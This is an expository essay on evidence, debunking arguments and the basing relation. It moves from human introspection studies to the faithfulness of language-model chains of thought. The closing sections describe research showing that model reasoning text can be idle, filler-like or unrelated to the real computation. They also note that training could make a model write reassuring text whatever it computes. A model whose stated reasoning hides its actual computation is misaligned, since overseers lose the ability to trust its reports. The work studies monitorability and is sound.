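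Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds. If an advocate would make the same speech whether or not her client was guilty, the ratio is 1, and her making it should not change anyone's mind. Suppose a colleague offers an argument in 90% of cases where the claim is true and 30% of cases where it is false. The ratio is 3, so a listener who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 75% likely, and one who started at 10% should move to 25%.

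A listener can make this adjustment without understanding the argument. If she understands it and has checked it thoroughly, she shouldn't count the ratio again in addition to the support from the premises. The fact that her colleague offered the argument was a sign that there were good reasons for the claim, and she can now see those reasons for herself. Similarly, a barometer reading adds nothing to a forecast once we know the air pressure.

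dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, argues that the ratio for a hired advocate is above 1, because convincing arguments are usually harder to make for false claims than for true ones. If an advocate could produce a convincing argument in 95% of true cases and 80% of false ones, the ratio would be about 1.2, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 54%. This seems right, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's view. The advocate's success in producing a convincing argument carries the information, whereas he would have written the same conclusion at the bottom of his sheet even if he had failed.

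Selection matters even when everything the speaker reports is true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes a coin that is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky's point is that the probability of a heads bias could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which tosses to report. The calculation for three possible rules gives:

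| The speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Report tosses 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 8 | 89% |
| Report three heads picked at random, if there are that many | 1.4 | 59% |
| Report every head | 1/16 | 6% |

Under the last rule, the listener can work out that the other seven tosses were tails. She learns little under the middle rule, because even a coin biased towards tails lands heads at least three times in ten tosses about 70% of the time.

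A true statement in favour of a claim can therefore make it less likely. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* contains a statistical model of this effect, in which each argument is a data point and the listener knows that some points are missing. For a simpler example, suppose a barrister always uses her best argument, and that she has a strong one in 80% of cases where her client is in the right but only 20% of cases where he isn't. She is then a quarter as likely to offer a weak argument when he is in the right as when he isn't. A judge who gave her client a 50% chance of being in the right should lower it to 20% after hearing a weak argument.

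Courts reduce the problem by hearing an advocate for each side, so that for each piece of evidence, someone has a motive to mention it. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, and less well when a question has many possible answers. He also warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments just because someone selected them. A listener who already knows her own side's best arguments has no reason to think the speaker is hiding better ones, so she should still treat the blue stamp as evidence.

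### Arguments that pass an imperfect check

Most arguments fall between proofs that a reader can verify completely and assertions that she has to take on trust. She can check them, but she will sometimes miss a mistake, as mathematicians do. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* distinguishes errors in which the proof was wrong but the theorem was true from those in which the theorem was also false.

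Suppose that an argument for a false claim passes a reader's check 10% of the time. If an author makes one attempt to argue for a false claim, it will probably not mislead her. But suppose that he makes 20 independent attempts, applies the same check himself, and shows her only an argument that passes. The probability that he will have at least one to show her is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The reader's check is as accurate as before, but it now gives her little protection against false claims. Suppose that arguments for true claims pass 90% of the time and arguments for false claims pass 10% of the time. If the author made a single attempt and it passed, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a claim that seemed 50% likely becomes 90% likely. If all she learns is that at least one of 20 attempts passed, the ratio is only about 1.14 and the claim becomes 53% likely, even though the argument she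 is reading may be exactly the same.

The author need not be dishonest. He may be sure of his conclusion, notice the flaws in his first 19 arguments, and think that the twentieth has none. So the number of arguments he discarded is relevant to a reader, even though it is not a premise of the one he kept.

The figure of 88% assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 20 rest on the same mistake, they will tend to pass or fail together, and the chance that at least one passes will stay closer to 10%. The quality of the check matters even more. If only one bad argument in a thousand could pass, 20 attempts would produce a passing argument about 2% of the time. If no bad argument could pass, making more attempts would not change that. The history of a proof therefore does not matter to a reader who can verify it with certainty, and it matters more to readers who are worse at checking.

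### Debunking a belief by its origin

People often say "you just believe that because you grew up there", or because it suits you. This is a *debunking argument*, which attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. In outline, it runs:

1. You believe the claim because of some influence, such as your upbringing.
2. That influence has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.
3. So you are not justified in believing it.

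Pointing out that someone believes a claim because of a coin toss or their upbringing does not show that the claim is false, since either can lead to a true belief. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, considers using such arguments to reject what other people tell us. As the title indicates, they also apply to our own beliefs.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a case in which explaining a belief doesn't undermine it. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. His memory of the name is part of a causal explanation of his belief, and it also gives his grounds. So the word "just" matters in a debunking argument. The debunker has to show that the explanation includes no good grounds for the belief, not merely that the belief has a cause.

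White also distinguishes two ways that a belief's origin can undermine its justification. The origin might prevent the belief from ever being justified, whether or not the believer knows about it, as the quarter seems to do. Or *learning* about the origin might remove a justification the believer had until then, as happened to Ye's detective when he learned about his coffee. White doubts that learning about an origin does much on its own to remove justification, and he questions the principles that imply it does.

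One such principle, that we should give up a belief on learning that we would have held it even if it had been false, is too strong. Someone who put a tray of water in a working freezer last night believes that it now contains ice. If the freezer had failed without her noticing as soon as she shut the door, the water would not have frozen, but she would still believe that it had. She can recognise this and still reasonably expect ice.

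A belief may also seem suspect if we would have held a different one had our lives gone differently. G. A. Cohen, who studied philosophy at Oxford, noticed that people trained there tended to accept a sharp distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. He admitted that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. White objects that in such cases the reason for doubt may be the disagreement itself. If many able philosophers at Harvard have considered the arguments and rejected the distinction, Cohen has a reason to be less confident, and he would have the same reason even if he had never been tempted to go there.

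This is a good objection to many debunking arguments, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose that years after the trial the juror has forgotten the evidence and the quarter. She is still sure that the defendant was guilty, and assumes she had good reasons. Then someone shows her a film of herself tossing the quarter. She should become less confident, even though nobody disagrees with her about the verdict. She had treated her own conviction as a sign that the evidence was strong, but the film shows that she might just as easily have been convinced of the opposite, so the likelihood ratio for her conviction is 1. Someone who shares White's doubts can accept this, because the film matters as evidence that her method was unreliable, not because it is a defect in a belief to have a cause.

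The juror can recover by reading the transcript, since the film does not affect the fingerprints. A person who doubts the religion or morality she grew up with may not have such an easy remedy, because her upbringing may also have shaped which arguments she finds convincing. If so, going over them again is not an independent check. She would learn more by finding out whether the same arguments convince people who grew up believing something else.

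## Mistakes about one's own reasons

The juror who watches the film of herself tossing the quarter learns that she was wrong about her own reasons. If basing is causal, anyone could make this mistake, because people can be wrong about what caused a belief, just as they can about what caused a headache. One philosopher has used this possibility to raise a doubt about all knowledge, and psychologists have looked for actual cases.

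### The debasing demon

Descartes imagined a demon who makes his beliefs false. In 2010, Jonathan Schaffer described a *debasing demon*, who can leave a person's beliefs true and her evidence adequate but makes her hold the beliefs on bad grounds. For example, she believes that she has hands, and she can see them, but she believes it only because she wishes it were so. The demon then makes it seem to her that she relied on her eyes. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, quote Schaffer's three premises, which are roughly these:

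1. To know something, a person must produce a belief that she properly bases on the evidence.
2. Any belief can arise on an improper basis.
3. When a belief arises that way, it can always seem later as if she had properly based it on the evidence.

This threatens more beliefs than Descartes' demon does. The demon cannot make "I exist" false while someone is thinking it, but that person could still believe it as a blind guess.

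As worded, the first premise is too strong. The juror who tossed a quarter and later came to rely on the testimony did not produce her belief properly, but she could still end up knowing that the defendant is guilty. Schaffer's demon must therefore also stop the belief from later coming to be based on the good evidence.

Even then, the premises show only that a belief could be debased. As Bondy and Carter point out, a sceptic also needs to claim that we cannot rule this out, and that we must rule it out to know anything. They think Schaffer accepts the second claim but does not argue for the first. Many epistemologists reject the second because they think knowledge requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. For example, we can know that the bird in the garden is a robin without checking that it isn't clockwork.

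Several critics accept that the demon is possible but deny that scepticism follows. Ballantyne and Evans (2013), in *Schaffer's Demon*, argue that the sceptic has to attack the justification condition on knowledge, and can do so only by denying a plausible thesis about justification. Conee (2015), in *Debasing Skepticism Refuted*, concedes that the demon could interfere without our being able to detect it by introspection, but argues that we can still be in a position to know that our apparent knowledge is genuine. This seems right when the demon is merely possible. The juror should lose confidence when she sees the film, but not merely because such a film could exist.

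### Whether the demon is possible

Bondy and Carter argue that the demon is impossible. Suppose that on Monday the demon makes Nora believe, because of a wish, that she has hands. On Tuesday he makes her think that she believes it because she can see them. To threaten her knowledge, he must ensure that she still bases her belief only on the wish. If she also based it on what she sees, that would justify it. Bondy and Carter check this story against each main theory of basing.

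| Theory of basing | Their objection to the story | Does it follow that she bases her belief on what she sees? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a reason to be good is enough | On Tuesday she judges that what she sees is a good reason | Yes |
| Judging a reason to be good is necessary | On Tuesday she does not judge the wish to be a good reason | No |
| The reason must sustain the belief and manifest a cognitive trait | The demon makes the wish sustain the belief by a deviant route | No |
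| The reason must be in the belief's history and manifest a cognitive trait | The demon made the wish produce the belief by a deviant route | No |

Each theory conflicts with some part of the story, but those in the last three rows conflict with it only by implying that Nora doesn't base her belief on the wish. The sceptic can accept that, because if knowledge requires basing, a belief with no basis isn't knowledge either. Cunningham, in *The Basis of Debasing Scepticism*, describes the scenario as one where the belief has a bad basis "or even no basis at all".

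The claim about deviance is also doubtful. Barry, the student who expects an A because he hopes for one, seems to manifest an ordinary human disposition to wishful thinking. A demon could give Nora a strong wish and let the same disposition produce her belief. Her wish would then cause her belief in the same way that Barry's hope causes his.

So the reply needs a theory on which a person can base a belief on a good reason that did not cause it. The doxastic theory in the first row allows this, and so does Swain's account, since Bondy and Carter argue that what Nora sees would have caused her belief if she had not had the wish. Causal theorists who reject both theories should accept that the demon is possible and answer the sceptic in some other way, perhaps as Conee does.

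Bondy and Carter also question an assumption that makes the demon seem possible. On this assumption, which Leite calls the *Spectatorial Conception*, what someone bases a belief on is already settled before she tries to justify it, so stating her reasons only reports that basis. Leite thinks that stating her reasons can instead settle the basis, as delivering checkmate wins a game. Bondy and Carter suggest that sincerely declaring a reason is enough to base a belief on it. Other facts can settle the basis for children, animals and adults who have declared nothing.

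They argue that someone who declares her reasons takes on a commitment and opens herself to criticism, whereas on the Spectatorial Conception she would only be offering a hypothesis about herself. But she could be doing both. A witness who swears that the car was red takes on a commitment about a fact that doesn't depend on her oath.

Bondy and Carter's other argument concerns two people who have the same beliefs about past crimes but learned them in a different order. When another crime occurs, the one who heard about burglaries most recently is more likely to believe, based on what he has heard, that it was a burglary. Bondy and Carter say the best explanation is that the two are inclined to offer different justifications. A causal theorist can explain the difference more simply by saying that recent memories have more influence on what people believe.

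### The stockings

Gilbert Harman wrote in 1970 that people can rarely state their reasons in any detail, and that when they wonder whether something is one of their reasons, they are wondering whether it influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson examined how well people can tell whether something influenced them.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, researchers posing as consumer surveyors showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. A similar survey of 378 people, using four different nightgowns, also found a preference for the right. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the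 effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They suggest that shoppers may inspect goods from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later ones.

Knit, sheerness and weave seem like plausible reasons for liking stockings. But the pairs did not differ in any of these, so a difference in quality cannot explain why anyone preferred the pair on the right.

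It doesn't follow that a shopper who mentioned the weave was wrong about her reason. Perhaps the last pair she handled felt finer to her:

*position of the stockings → impression that the weave is finer → belief that this pair is the best*

If so, she based her belief on the impression, and the pair's position helped cause the belief but wasn't one of her reasons for it. She was wrong to deny that position had any effect, but right about why she thought the pair was best. If she felt no difference and thought of the weave only when the interviewer asked, she was rationalising. The study doesn't show which happened.

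It also can't show that shoppers ignore weave. All four pairs had the same weave, so no difference in weave could have affected anyone's choice.

### Other missed and imagined causes

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Some of the pairs were meant to cue particular answers. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made students more likely to answer "Tide". On average, the cues raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given an answer, students almost never mentioned the words they had memorised, although nearly all could remember them. Instead, they gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

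Given these figures, many of the students could have been right. Out of 100 students with a cue, about 20 would give the expected answer, but about 10 of those would have given it without the cue. The mother's detergent could fully explain those 10 answers and partly explain the others. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may often have been right that something else was a more important cause.

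People can also mistake an effect for a cause. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, and those who saw the cold version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They said these features had made them dislike him, when his coldness had made them dislike the features.

People sometimes report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. Removing it made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

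Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer questions about their reasons by judging which causes are plausible, not by observing their own thinking. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may just be relying on the general idea that people enjoy parties for that reason, after checking that his worst enemies weren't there.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this explanation by asking women to read a job application and judge the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each fact had influenced their judgements. Observers who had not seen the application guessed how such facts would influence their own judgements. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

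| Judgement of the applicant | Women's reports and the actual effects | Women's reports and the observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the women and the observers were very accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to matter. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The first row also shows that stated reasons can be correct. An accurate report of a cause is useful even if the person worked it out as an outsider would.

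### Criticisms

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each compares group averages for only five facts. A woman who was unusually influenced by the spilled coffee, and knew it, would hardly affect the correlations. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the study found evidence that the women had some access to their own thinking.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other limitations. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they turned out to be no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And the studies don't show that people could never report accurately, for instance if someone interrupted them during a decision and asked. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats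 Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with Ericsson and Simon as typical of the polarised debate about introspection. Ericsson and Simon objected that psychologists too often fail to distinguish what people say while solving a problem from what they say when questioned afterwards.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stocking study. It claims that introspection is supposed to tell us about the process of deciding, not what caused that process, and that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it is less help if a causal theory of basing is true, because someone who wants to know her reasons must then find out what caused her belief, whatever we call the method she uses.

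### Choice blindness

The stocking study found a pattern across a group, so it can't show that any particular shopper was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a method that could identify individual mistakes. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice.

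The researchers had 354 switched trials after excluding two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of these trials (13%). The figure was no more than 26% even counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something and could pick out a switched photograph. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the faces made no difference.

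The rest explained choices they had not made. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as his reason. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a woman who wasn't smiling. They seem to have remembered something of their real reason.

Independent raters compared these explanations with explanations of choices that the experimenter had left alone, and found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident they were. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, on which people might normally invent their reasons. That goes further than the evidence. Most banknotes can be real even if we can't tell a good forgery from a real one just by looking. Similarly, people's reasons can usually be real even if, as seems to be the case, we can't tell an invented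 reason from a real one just by examining the explanation.

The dark-haired case can also be read more charitably. After the switch, the man may have come to think the woman in front of him was more attractive, and her dark hair may now be his reason for thinking so. Bondy and Carter could say that his sincere declaration made it his reason. But no declaration can make dark hair the reason he pointed at a blonde woman a few seconds earlier.

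Johansson and colleagues had already found the effect in three smaller computer experiments, each with 18 to 22 people, who detected between 19% and 37% of the switches. The same laboratory later found it with taste and smell. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly swapped them. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. According to *The Psychologist*, giving people a stronger motive to care about the choice did not change the detection rate. These results make it unlikely that the effect is limited to photographs, but they are not independent replications because they come from the original researchers.

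All these choices were also quick and unimportant. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the switches at once if told to look for them. Someone who has spent a week thinking about a verdict may remember her reasons much better than someone who glanced at two faces.

### Testing a stated reason

Someone who sincerely states her reasons may still be wrong about them, because she is giving her opinion about what caused her belief, and she may have formed that opinion by asking what would usually cause such a belief. The shoppers who denied that position mattered were sincere, as far as anyone could tell.

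A better test is to change the supposed reason and see whether shoppers choose differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of shoppers choose the pair on the right when all four are identical. We could put a coarser pair on the right for another group of shoppers, assigned at random. If only 10% choose it, weave matters. To find out whether position affects the choice through the feel of the stockings, we could let a third group look at them without touching. If these shoppers no longer prefer the right, the feel of the last pair was probably part of the explanation.

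Asking people what they *would* have thought is also unreliable. Students whose copies of *Rabbit, Run* lacked the description of the crib predicted that it would have increased the emotional impact, the same mistake made by students who had read it. When Johansson and colleagues described their own experiment as hypothetical to people who had missed every switch, 84% said that they would have noticed.

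Experiments on groups give averages, so they may not tell us why a particular shopper chose as she did. We could test her repeatedly with different arrangements, but she would remember her earlier answers and might try to be consistent. A negative result also wouldn't prove that her stated reason had no effect, since her choice may have been overdetermined, like the verdict of Ruth, the juror who relied on both the fingerprints and the eyewitness.

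## Applying the basing relation to the stated reasoning of language models

People usually explain a choice after making it. A language model can write out its reasoning before giving its final answer, in text called a *chain of thought*. This text comes early enough to influence the answer but may not influence it, just as the weave of the stockings may not have influenced the shoppers who mentioned it.

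A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates how probable each possible next token is given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives the example of a model that always picks the most probable token and would continue "The cat" with "sat". If we give this model "The cat sat" instead, we get the same sentence, which means it makes no difference whether the model or someone else wrote "sat". So the model computes its answer from both the prompt and its own chain of thought.

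There is a theoretical reason to expect the chain of thought to matter. A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass cannot in general carry out a search in which each step depends on the last and harder problems need more steps. Writing the steps down gets around this limit because each pass can build on results already written. This shows that written steps can be essential to reaching a conclusion, but not that they are in a particular case.

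### Three causal structures

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, ask models questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Suppose a model writes "Tungsten is 74 and carbon is 6, so the sum is 80", and then answers 80. The text and the answer could be related in three ways:

1. **The text produces the answer.** The model writes 74 and 6, and computes its answer from those written numbers.
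2. **A hidden computation produces both.** The network works out 80 internally, and this leads it both to write the text and to give the answer.
3. **Both routes operate.** The network works out 80 internally and also computes it from the written numbers.

The model always computes its answer from an input that includes the text, so the structures differ in whether the text's content affects the answer. Suppose we change 74 to 75 before the model answers. Under the first structure, the answer becomes 81. Under the second, it is still 80. Under the third, the result depends on which route determines the answer when the routes lead to different ones.

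Under the second structure, the text does not cause the answer but can still be evidence about it, as a barometer reading is evidence of a storm. If the network had wrongly retrieved 47 for tungsten, it would probably have written 47 and answered 53. Anyone who saw 47 in the text would have good reason to distrust the answer, even though correcting the text would not correct it. So a chain of thought can be informative even if editing it has no effect on the answer.

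A model's stated reasoning is informative only while the same computation controls both the text and the answer. If developers trained a model to write reassuring text whatever it computed internally, reading the text would not reveal what the model had computed.

### Text that helps whatever its content

A chain of thought could cause an answer through a deviant causal chain, like the one that led from the thunder to the belief about lightning. For example, each extra token gives the network another position at which to calculate, which might help it reach the answer regardless of what the text says.

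Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced a model's chain of thought with a row of dots, called *filler tokens*. In one task, the model had to decide whether a list contained three entries whose digits in each position added up to a multiple of 10. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. The model failed at this task when it had to answer immediately, but it got every answer right when dots came between the list and the answer. A network can do this by adding one pair of entries at each dot, then checking in the next layer whether a third entry completes any of the sums.

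The model was very small, with 34 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It learned to use the dots only because its training included worked solutions that split the problem into independent sums. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues also note that filler did not improve the performance of two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

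Some larger models now benefit from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on other tasks. For example, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24% at adding two numerical facts, such as atomic numbers. The content of the filler also had some effect, since scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than orderly ones.

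Researchers could also read intermediate results, such as the two atomic numbers, from the network's internal states at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, these states still contained the two numbers but not their total. Copying the states from one problem to another pushed the second answer towards the first, so the model was using them. If anything here resembles a reason, it is these hidden numbers, while the dots are more like a background condition that reasoning needs.

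A closer match for a deviant chain would be text that has a readable meaning but helps for some other reason. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied something close to this in *Beyond Semantics*, where they trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving a path, each model wrote a *trace*, a log of the cells a standard search algorithm would explore. The researchers could check every trace mechanically, which is hardly possible with ordinary prose.

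They also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the log of a search through a different maze. The table shows how the models did on new mazes of the kind they had trained on.

| Kind of maze | Traces in training | Mazes solved | Solutions with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
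| Loops possible | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Loops possible | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Models trained on swapped traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, even though none of their correct paths followed a valid trace. Writing a trace helped, since a model trained on paths alone solved only a tenth of the mazes, but the trace can't have helped by recording a correct search of the maze. In a smaller experiment, mixing correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them restored it. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the training data matters more than meaning.

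The researchers swapped the traces during training, not while a model was solving a maze. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to benefit from a trace without following it, but it does not show that the models trained on correct traces ignored theirs. These models were also small, with about 380 million parameters, and were trained only on mazes. The researchers report largely consistent results from fine-tuning an existing model with 8 billion parameters, though they cannot know what it had learned in its earlier training.

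Another result may be more relevant to commercial models, whose developers often reward correct answers without checking the reasoning. The researchers gave this kind of training to the model that had learned from correct traces of mazes with possible loops. The proportion of mazes it solved rose from 56% to 89%, but the proportion of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

None of this shows that chains of thought in general work like dots. According to Pfau and colleagues, written steps can help a model with problems that are beyond a single pass because their steps must be done in sequence, but filler cannot. Brauer and colleagues found different internal calculations with the two kinds of text. With dots, the intermediate results were spread across the filler in the order the model forms them when it answers immediately. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result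 appeared internally just before the model wrote it down.

### Idle steps and repeated steps

A chain of thought can also include a step that has no effect on the answer. Such a step resembles an idle reason, like the proof that Lehrer's lawyer understands but that does not affect his belief.

Sometimes the text itself shows that a stated step did not contribute to the conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a model that wrongly calculates the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle as 16, but later uses 13 when adding up the sides, without mentioning the change. If the other sides are 5 and 12, using 16 would have given a perimeter of 33 instead of the correct 30, so the model cannot have based its answer of 30 on the calculation it wrote down.

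Such steps may be common. A 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in chains of thought had minimal causal effect on answers to mathematics questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Removing half the steps barely reduced accuracy.

But a step may still help cause the answer even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Suppose the model adds 74 and 6, writes 80, then checks the sum and writes 80 again. If either line would have been enough, removing only one would not change the answer, as with Ruth's verdict. To test whether the written sums matter at all, we would have to remove both.

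Even then, the network may have the sum internally. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that networks can reach the same result by several routes, and that another route can take over when researchers block one, which they call the "Hydra effect". If the other route was already contributing, the answer is overdetermined. If it starts to operate only after the block, it resembles the eyewitness testimony that Omar never used. In their example, a model still answers 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is removed from its calculation of √144, and they conclude that it was not relying on the step. Their own evidence of backup routes weakens this conclusion, because the model may have relied on the step originally and used a memorised fact after the step was removed.

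### Representation and influence

Researchers often ask whether a chain of thought is *faithful*, meaning roughly that it reflects what produced the answer. This can mean that the text describes what produced the answer or that the text helped to produce it, and either can be true without the other.

| Chain of thought | Does it describe what produced the answer? | Does its content influence the answer? |
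|---|---|---|
| A calculation from which the model takes its answer | Yes | Yes |
| An accurate report of a hidden calculation that is enough by itself | Yes | No |
| An argument that affects the answer but omits a bias that also affects it | Only partly | Yes |
| An invented justification for an answer already settled | No | No |

Barez and colleagues distinguish causal chains of thought from faithful ones. They call a chain of thought *causal* if changing or removing its steps would change the answer, but note that it may still leave out other things that mattered. They count a chain of thought as faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes.

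This definition of faithfulness is stricter than the ordinary meaning of the word. If the juror who tossed a quarter says that she decided by tossing it, her account is faithful in the ordinary sense, but it fails the soundness requirement because her reasoning is terrible. An accurate report of a hidden calculation fails the dependence requirement, even though it would give readers the information they wanted. It seems better to assess soundness separately, as Nwadike and colleagues do when they list faithfulness and validity as different things to measure.

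However, the main complaint in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* is that papers treat chains of thought as a way of interpreting the model, and this does not depend on the paper's definition. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated them this way, but a readable text is not enough to interpret a model. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough estimate from something like a lookup table with other calculations. When asked how it got the answer, though, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. People learn to add this way at school, so the description may show only what such explanations usually look like. Similarly, the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies gave reasons that anyone would have found plausible.

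### Whether the outputs lack a proper basis

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, March 2026) applies the basing relation directly to language models. It argues that their outputs systematically lack proper basing, because their successes do not come from their explanations.

The evidence comes from two tasks. In the first, a model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 settings of a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. In the second, it chose among 24 settings for training a neural network. Each time, the model also explained what its choice would do, and the explanation counted as correct if the measurements changed as predicted.

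| Task | Choices that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | 72% | 41% |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler trial, for example, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which happen when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In one training trial, the model correctly recognized that training had become unstable, but its fix made the results worse.

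Chacón Sartori concludes that the "because of" relation fails in both tasks. But a right answer given with a wrong explanation shows, at most, that the answer did not rest on that explanation, not that it had no basis. The paper itself suggests a basis when it attributes the successful compiler choices to useful rules of thumb that the model had acquired in training. It also counts craftsmen's actions as properly based when they act well because of experience they cannot put into words. A model that acted on good rules of thumb and explained itself badly would be in much the same position, except that it would give a fluent explanation and the craftsmen give none.

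The compiler test does not rule out that the model based its choices on its explanations. Suppose a ship's doctor gives sailors lemons because he thinks acid cures scurvy. The sailors recover because lemons contain vitamin C, but his mistaken theory still explains why he gave them lemons. Similarly, the model may have chosen its setting because of its mistaken prediction about cache misses. The triangle case is different because the written figure leads to a different answer from the one the model gave.

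The training task has the same problem in reverse. A doctor can choose a treatment because of a correct diagnosis, and the treatment can still fail. The model's remedy is commonly used for the kind of instability it had diagnosed, which if anything suggests that the diagnosis guided the choice.

To test for basing, we would have to change the model's explanation while leaving its measurements alone, and see whether it then chose a different setting. Chacón Sartori's experiments instead test whether the explanations are true, by comparing them with the systems they describe. The gap between the two columns is still a good reason not to infer from a successful choice that its explanation is correct, or the reverse. But the paper covers only two tasks, and Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the scores for explanations could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points.

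### What we can ask without deciding whether models have beliefs

Basing requires a belief, and whether language models have beliefs is controversial. Chacón Sartori avoids the question by defining terms such as "grounded" by what a system does, without claiming that it has any inner experience. Højer thinks even "reasoning" is the wrong word, and that we should speak of statistical inference instead.

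We can ask most of the causal questions whichever of these views is right. For example, we can ask whether changing the 74 in the model's text would change its answer, whether the answer would change as arithmetic requires, and whether a written 47 makes a wrong answer more likely. McCain's tests for direct and actual causes also work for numbers in a text or a network, because they apply to factors of any kind.

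Other theories of basing are harder to apply. On Ye's account, a person bases a belief on a reason only if she believes that the reason supports it. A causal test on a chain of thought cannot show that a model meets this condition, because the test cannot show that the model is capable of believing anything. Philosophers could therefore disagree about whether a model's answer was based on its written steps, even if the answer depended on those steps in every way we can test.

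### Kambhampati and Bubeck

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that we should stop reading chains of thought as reasoning. They accept that the text often improves answers, but deny that a reader can rely on it to show how the model reached an answer or to decide whether to trust that answer. They add that the text may resemble human reasoning only because the models learned from human writing.

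They suggest, as a speculation, that a chain of thought is an addition to the prompt that makes success more likely:

P(the model solves the problem, given the problem and the added text) > P(the model solves the problem, given the problem alone)

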